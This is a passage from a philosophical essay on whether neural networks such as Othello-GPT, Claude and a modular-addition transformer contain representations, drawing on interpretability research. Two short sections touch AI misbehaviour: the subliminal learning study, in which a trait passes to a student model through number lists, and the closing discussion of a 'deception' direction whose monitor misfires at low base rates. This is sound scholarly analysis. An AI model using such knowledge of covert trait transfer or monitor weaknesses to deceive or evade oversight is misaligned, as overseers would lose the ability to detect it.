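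Similarly, in the same study, a network trained to report the whole Othello board often reported a wrong board that allowed the same next moves as the right one. Training rewards a network more for distinguishing situations that call for different predictions than for distinguishing those that don't. The theorems about agents' memory had the same limit.

Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune and colleagues raised a broader worry in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025). They compared pairs of small networks that produce the same picture, such as a skull. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and outputs its brightness. One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they found interesting. The researchers trained the other by the usual method to copy the finished picture.

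The two skulls look the same, but changing the networks' weights has very different effects. In the Picbreeder network, changing a single weight could open and close the mouth while the rest of the skull stayed intact. In the trained network, similar changes distorted the picture in ways that made no sense as changes to a skull. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's internal organisation "fractured" because it handles one regularity, such as the symmetry of the face, in several disconnected pieces, and "entangled" because things that should be independent affect each other. Their fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that ordinary training may produce similar disorder in large models and impair their generalisation and creativity.

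It remains a conjecture that large models have fractured representations. A network that only has to draw one skull gains nothing from representing the mouth separately from the eyes, but a language model is trained on the same facts in many combinations and may benefit from keeping them separate. Othello-GPT developed an orderly code for squares and their owners through ordinary training on 20 million varied games, which suggests that varied data can help produce orderly representations. The local rules it uses to compute the board look more fractured, so one network may well have both kinds of structure.

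### Larger models

In large language models, researchers usually don't know in advance which states to look for. One method is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Yetman describes how Adly Templeton and colleagues applied it to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. They found a feature that was active when a text concerned the Golden Gate Bridge. When they fixed it at ten times its original value, the model brought up the bridge where it otherwise wouldn't have, and described itself as the bridge. The feature clearly affects what the model writes, but a test at such an extreme value provides less evidence about its role in ordinary use.

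In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model had written any of the second line, which ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit", and when they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led sensibly to that word.

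The final word of an unwritten line is a clear example of an absent target. The state that stands in for it affects the words leading up to it as well as the final word itself, and the researchers could replace that state with another of the same kind and get a suitable new line. This comes close to meeting all of Haugeland's conditions, and the model resembles Schlosser's planner, who adjusts many small steps to a single aim. But this is a favourable example, and Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

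The search for beliefs about hidden states has made less progress in large models. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked for triangles and similar shapes among the features of Google's Gemma-2-9B. The search produced 13 candidates. Features can form a triangle without encoding a belief if each one covers its own kind of text, so Levinson checked whether a position in the shape predicted the model's next word better than the best single feature did. Five candidates passed at least one version of this test.

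Steering the model towards a corner of the shape also seemed to have the expected effect in only one of the five. Its corners apparently correspond to writing in the first, second and third person. The score for steering was 0.42, but one of the randomly assembled groups of features that Levinson used as a control scored 0.36. Levinson calls the findings preliminary. With a machine that prints letters, researchers can calculate the correct belief after every letter and compare it with the activations, but nobody has a list of correct beliefs for ordinary English.

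## Explaining neural networks without representations

When researchers edit Othello-GPT's internal code for the board, the network's next move changes as the rules of Othello predict. The code is naturally described as representing the board, but an anti-representationalist can accept the result and still question whether explaining it requires that description.

Whether a neural network can be explained without representations depends on what an explanation should do. It should let us predict how the network will respond to new inputs, such as a face photographed in bad light, and what will happen if someone changes an activation or a weight. It should also account for why training produced this behaviour rather than another that fits the training data equally well.

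With a complete list of the weights, anyone with a computer can trivially make both kinds of prediction by running the network. But this doesn't tell us what to expect before we run it, so an explanation should also be much shorter than the network itself. Representational explanations are short. For example, "The network treats B4 as the opponent's disc" covers a great many moves in a few words. A non-representational explanation has to do about as well.

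### Direct fit

In *Direct-fit to nature*, Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) compare training a neural network to evolution, which adapts fish to water without anyone working out the laws of fluids. They argue that training likewise fits a network to its data without modelling the rules that produced the data. With enough weights and examples, the network can handle a new case by interpolation, which means treating it like similar examples from its training.

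They trained a network with three hidden layers of 300 units to reproduce a sine wave from 10,000 points with x between −5 and 5. The network had about 180,600 weights, although a formula with one adjustable number describes the curve. It did as well as the formula on new points in that range but failed outside it. They then made the curve follow an arbitrary path outside the original range and retrained the network on 30,000 points between −15 and 15. The network fitted the new curve well, which the sine formula could not have done. In their view, anyone who finds a "sine wave" in the first network does so only because the researchers put one in the data.

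This gives fairly good predictions about new inputs. Hasson and colleagues expect a face-recognition network trained only on Western faces to do badly on East Asian ones, as people with similarly limited experience do. It also helps explain the results of training. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained a network on images with randomly shuffled labels. It memorised nearly all of them but could not label new images. When trained with the correct labels, the same network learned the training images equally well and could also label new ones. The data caused this difference, so an explanation based only on the network's internals would have left out the cause.

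But an explanation based on interpolation also needs to say which cases count as close together. Averaging two photographs of the same person pixel by pixel usually produces a blur, not a third photograph of that person. FaceNet, a network that Hasson and colleagues discuss, turns the 145,200 numbers in a photograph into 128, and training places photographs of the same person close together in this smaller space. Interpolation works there because distance corresponds to differences between people rather than in lighting.

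Hasson and colleagues warn against treating the structure of this space as a property of the network, since it largely reflects the structure of the world. But an inner structure that mirrors differences between people, and that the network uses to tell them apart, is what defenders of structural representation look for. Direct fit may explain how this structure arises, but the structure could still be a representation. We also can't predict from direct fit what would happen if someone changed one of the 128 numbers.

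### Too many possible photographs

Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, argues that any system that behaves intelligently in the world must contain representations. The argument starts with a 1,542,984-pixel greyscale photograph of a cat. Each pixel can have one of 256 shades, so there are 256^1,542,984 possible images of that size. Even two pixels allow 65,536 combinations. No system could store a response to each image or see more than a tiny fraction of them in training. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of quantities that make up an input, a problem known as the "curse of dimensionality".

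Networks with only tens of millions of weights recognise cats they have never seen. Poldrack attributes this to their design, which suits the physical world. Nearby pixels usually belong together, for example, and a cat is still a cat if it moves a little to the left. Many image networks exploit this by applying the same small filter across the whole image. A three-by-three filter has nine weights, whereas using separate weights at every position in the cat photograph would require nearly 14 million. Poldrack concludes that intelligent systems must contain inner states that systematically reflect the structure of the world.

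The argument rules out a look-up table. It also rules out interpolation without a built-in bias, because in such an enormous space almost every new image is far from all the old ones. But Hasson and colleagues can accept both conclusions, since they already require a structured world and a training method that keeps the network from fitting noise. The disagreement is about whether a suitable bias amounts to a representation, and it need not. A learner that can only fit straight lines contains no state that stands for straightness, and a filter repeated across an image contains no state that stands for the fact that cats can move.

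Poldrack has separate evidence for representations, including units that respond to dog faces or floppy ears, and how closely such networks match recordings from monkeys' brains. Poldrack also argues that networks can misrepresent, as when a change too slight for people to notice makes a network classify a panda as a gibbon. One might reply that the "gibbon" unit really represents "gibbons, or pandas altered in this way", so the network made no mistake. Poldrack answers that we know what the network was supposed to do, because its training penalised wrong labels. This works for an image classifier, but language models are first trained to predict tokens. From that standard alone, we could tell when a model had predicted the wrong token, but not whether an inner state was about Paris.

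Michael Anderson and Heather Champion replied in *Some dilemmas for an account of neural representation* (2021) that Poldrack describes neuroscientists' use of "representation" well but doesn't show that the states in question really are representations. Neuroscientists could restrict the word to the narrower class of states that Poldrack ends up with, which might separate their notion from the one psychologists use. Or they could keep the broad, psychological sense and accept that the states found in networks and brains don't qualify. This is a fair objection to the claim that representations are necessary. It doesn't count against a particular state that passes a stricter test, and we can't tell in advance from the curse of dimensionality which states will pass.

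### Attunement to structure in the data

In *Debt-free intelligence*, Davies-Barton, Raja and colleagues apply Gibson's view of perception to neural networks. They begin with Daniel Dennett's complaint that a theorist who calls an inner event a "message" assumes that something inside can read it, and so takes out a "loan of intelligence". A telegraph operator can read Morse code only because they already know it. Likewise, if perception is decoding, the theorist must explain how the brain got its code book.

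Davies-Barton and colleagues take as their test case the autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. Suppose every training input is a pair whose second number is double the first, such as (1, 2) or (3, 6). A network with a single middle unit can reproduce these pairs without anyone supplying a code book if the unit copies the first number and the output layer doubles it to get the second. They conclude that the network adjusts, or "resonates", to structure in its data, and that we needn't describe it as sending messages or building a model.

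They recognise that designers build in assumptions, for instance that similar inputs should get similar outputs. But these are facts about the conditions in which the network works well, not beliefs that the network uses. They quote the psychologist William Warren's example of a water beetle larva whose prey floats on the surface of a pond. Swimming towards the light brings the larva to its prey because light comes from above, and the larva doesn't need to represent that fact.

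That seems right about built-in assumptions but less convincing about the middle unit. The unit could also have held half of the second number, and the network would have reproduced every training pair just as well. The two networks are attuned to the same structure but respond differently to the unfamiliar pair (4, 5). The one that copies the first number returns (4, 8), while the one that halves the second returns (2.5, 5). To predict the output, we have to know what the unit tracks. Davies-Barton and colleagues acknowledge a related gap. They don't know whether a network would be interpolating between patterns in the light, between actions, or both when an object approaches.

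In *Black Boxes and Theory Deserts*, Faries and Raja use the same approach to derive a testable prediction about what psychologists call tau, the rough time to collision that an observer can get from an approaching object's widening image. If the image is 0.10 radians wide and grows by 0.05 radians per second, the collision is about two seconds away. A brain that uses tau can ignore the object's colour and shape. Faries and Raja predict that if a deep network is a good model of such a brain, the network's activity as a whole will vary with tau.

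This would narrow the search through millions of activations, but Faries and Raja admit that it leaves open how the network detects tau. If researchers found the activity that detects tau and showed that it controlled the network's braking, it would meet Harding's criteria for representation, as long as it could also misrepresent tau. The anti-representationalist could fairly reply that the signal is present the whole time, as it is for the steam engine's governor. Language models are a harder case for the ecological approach. The laws of optics connect an expanding image to an approaching object, but no law of nature connects the word "Paris" to the city, and much of what people write about isn't present when they write.

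### Habit and grip

A different proposal, *Rejecting Cognitivism* (Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito, 2023), borrows its vocabulary for deep learning from phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that describes experience from the first-person point of view. It takes from Maurice Merleau-Ponty the idea that experiences settle into habits, as sediment settles in water, instead of remaining stored as separate items. On this view, training gives a network a "grip" on its data, and using the network engages the whole habit. Imagining a red thing would then mean reactivating part of the process of seeing red, rather than retrieving a stored symbol for the colour.

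Faces look strange upside down because people have little practice seeing them that way, and the comparison suggests that a network trained only on upright faces should also fail when they are inverted. Beckmann and colleagues argue that if the network had translated the face into symbols, it could simply have reversed the rotation. They also mention RotNet, a network trained to tell how far a picture has been turned. It attends strongly to the orientation of faces and objects, much as people seem to use familiar things to tell which way is up.

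But a network without symbols can still have representations. Beckmann and colleagues mainly oppose inner symbols that match things one to one, as in traditional AI, and Clark and Toribio's modest notion of representation doesn't require such symbols. Saying that experience has settled into the weights also doesn't tell us which weights to change. Beckmann and colleagues partly avoid this criticism because they aim to relate networks to experience and set aside the question of what exists outside it. But they do make one claim about mechanisms, which is that breaking networks down into operations on symbols "seems nowhere near". A small network that does arithmetic comes closer to being broken down this way than they expected.

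### What the training explains

Many successful explanations of language models don't mention inner states. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Tom McCoy, Shunyu Yao and colleagues reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is likely text, even in tasks where likelihood shouldn't matter. They tested this on GPT-4 with a cipher that shifts each letter thirteen places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of the messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13 percent when it was improbable.

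However, the content of the training data is not always enough to explain the result. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They trained a copy of the original model on these lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before training. The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different starting weights.

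A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model has one weight, w, its liking for owls is 3w, and a number it writes is 2w. Training a teacher to like owls raises its w from 1 to 1.5, so the teacher writes 3 instead of 2. A student that also starts with w = 1 and learns to write 3 must raise w to 1.5, which raises its liking for owls from 3 to 4.5. In a student with different starting weights, the number and the liking for owls might depend on different weights. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version of this result for small training steps. The explanation uses only the weights and the training rule, and it doesn't require the numbers to represent owls.

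Explanations of this kind are useful for understanding why training had a certain effect, but less helpful when the same data allow several results. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues found that transformers trained on questions that fitted two grammatical rules ended up following one or the other. We can't learn from the data alone which rule a given network follows or how to change it, so we also have to test the network or look inside it.

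### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues worked out in detail how a small transformer adds two numbers from 0 to 112, where the sum starts again from 0 after 112. For 100 and 20 the answer is 7, because 120 − 113 = 7. Each number is given as an arbitrary token, so nothing in the input shows that 20 comes just before 21. The researchers trained the network on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got the training pairs right but most of the others wrong. Much later in training, it got almost all of the others right too.

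The calculation can first be described as mathematics about activations. Imagine a circle divided into 113 equal steps of about 3.19 degrees. The token "100" then goes with an angle A of 318.6 degrees and the token "20" with an angle B of 63.7 degrees. The network's early activations contain the cosines and sines of such angles:

cos A = 0.7499, sin A = −0.6615

cos B = 0.4428, sin B = 0.8966

Later parts of the network multiply these activations together and combine the results, which has the effect of two formulas from school trigonometry:

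cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0.3321 + 0.5931 = 0.925

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = −0.2929 + 0.6724 = 0.379

These are the cosine and sine of 22.3 degrees, which is seven steps around the circle. The output layer then gives each possible answer, with its own angle C, the score

cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C

The score is 1 for the answer 7 but 0.998 for 8, which is uncomfortably close. The network avoids this problem by using several circles at once. In the network that Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied most closely, one step in the numbers moved the angle by 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 steps, depending on the circle. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5, while the answer one too high scores

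0.712 − 0.367 − 0.651 − 0.692 − 0.969 = −1.97

A formula of this kind accounted for about 95 percent of the variation in the network's scores. Removing one of the five circles made the answers much worse, while removing the rest of the signal did no harm.

We can also describe the same process in terms of represented numbers. The network represents 100 and 20 as positions on a clock face with 113 hours, turns the first position by the angle of the second, and reads off the hour. This description is much easier to remember, and it shows why turning gives correct sums. It also suggests an experiment in which we replace the activations for 100 with those for 50, and the network should then output 70. But the equations predict this too, so once we have them, describing the process in terms of represented numbers adds no new prediction about this network.

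The equations don't even determine which numbers the states represent. Suppose every token stands for double its usual number, wrapping around to 0 after 112. Then "100" stands for 87, "20" for 40 and "7" for 14. When the network adds "100" and "20" and gives "7", it is still correct, because 87 + 40 = 127 and 127 − 113 = 14. The same is true of every pair, so the training pairs fit both readings. Our reason for preferring the ordinary reading, that people use "100" to mean a hundred, is a fact about people rather than about the network.

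A description of what the states represent can also leave out something we need. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong, Ziming Liu and colleagues found networks that also place the numbers on circles but add them differently. These networks take the point halfway between the two positions. For 100 and 20 this is (0.596, 0.118), which lies at an angle of 11.2 degrees, half of the 22.3 degrees for the answer. If the two positions are nearly opposite each other, the halfway point is close to the centre and gives a much weaker signal. Both kinds of network represent numbers on a circle, so we need a description of the calculation to predict which pairs will be hard on a given circle.

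We also don't need content to explain why the network changed from memorising to adding. Vikrant Varma, Rohin Shah and colleagues proposed in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) that a penalty on large weights causes the change. Memorising more pairs requires larger weights, whereas a general method needs the same weights however many pairs there are. Above some number of training pairs, the general method therefore needs smaller weights than memorising does. They correctly predicted that a network that had learned to add would go back to memorising if its training continued on too few pairs. Together, equations and a theory of training meet all the demands on an explanation of this network without appealing to representations.

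That is a strong result for the anti-representationalist, but addition is an unusually favourable task. It is already mathematics, so a mathematical account of the network is also an account of the task. In Othello-GPT, equations about activations would be correct, but they would not explain why the moves are legal unless we also matched the activations to squares and discs.

### Three views of what the labels mean

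Realists about representation, such as Ramsey (2021), hold that some inner states stand for things whether or not anyone finds it useful to say so. A realist can admit that nothing in the addition network favours 100 over 87 and still say that its states represent positions in a cycle, since those are the same on both readings. This content is less specific than the label "100" suggests.

The philosopher Frances Egan separates the theory proper of a computing system from what she calls a gloss. The theory proper specifies the function that the system computes, and for Egan this includes treating its states as standing for numbers or other mathematical objects. The gloss treats the states as being about things in the system's surroundings, which connects the mathematics to the ability we wanted to understand. If people on a planet with 113-hour days used the addition network to work out arrival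 times, we would gloss its states as hours, but the theory of the network would be the same.

In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Richmond asks what scientists do with the notion of representation. Someone who finds an unfamiliar computer on a beach can treat its electrical pulses as 1s and 0s, and then use logic to model how one pulse leads to another. Similarly, researchers worked out what a pin and slot did in the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek geared device, by comparing their motion with the uneven motion of the moon. In both cases, someone who talks of representations projects the structure of one domain onto another, and this succeeds if the resulting model of causes is accurate. Richmond thinks we can judge this without defining representation, just as an ecologist can explain a fall in fish numbers by a loss of trees without defining "tree".

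Richmond's view fits the practice of interpretability well, and it avoids the argument over whether the governor "really" represents speed. A realist will ask why the structure of the board works so well as a model of Othello-GPT. Presumably it does because the network has states that correspond to the discs and guide its moves. Richmond can accept this explanation and decline to ask whether it amounts to representation. But for someone who already accepts Haugeland's conditions or Harding's criteria, accepting the explanation is nearly the same as accepting that the network has representations.

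Suppose a researcher finds a direction in a language model's activations and labels it "Paris". A realist treats the label as a claim that could be false even if it is useful. The direction might instead track capital cities in general, or the word "Paris", which also occurs in "Paris, Texas". The researcher should test it on texts that describe the city without naming it and texts that use the name for something else. For Egan, the researcher should first say what the direction does in the computation and then offer "Paris" as a gloss that helps readers. On Richmond's view, the researcher is inviting us to use facts about Paris as a model of the network. If that model is good, replacing the direction with one for Rome should change the network's outputs about the city's language, country and river together.

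The label "deception" is riskier. On a realist view, a direction that is active when a model lies may still represent lying in fiction, or being caught. A monitor that relied on it could then flag a summary of a detective novel and miss a lie in a business email.

If the label is a gloss, it depends on the setting in which researchers chose it. Suppose the direction is active in 90 percent of deceptive replies and 5 percent of honest ones. In a test where half of the replies are deceptive, about 95 percent of the replies that activate it are deceptive. If only one reply in a thousand is deceptive in ordinary use, that share falls below 2 percent. The activations and the calculation are the same in both settings, but "deception detector" is a poor description in ordinary use, because nearly all the replies that activate the direction are honest.

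Richmond's approach would require the most from the researcher here, because deception has a lot of structure. A deceiver believes one thing and says another to mislead a listener. A model of the network based on this structure predicts separate states for what is true, what the listener believes and what the speaker is trying to achieve. Changing the state for the listener's beliefs should change which lie the network tells, or whether it lies at all. If researchers find only a single direction that becomes active around lies, they have a possible warning sign but not yet an explanation of how the network deceives.
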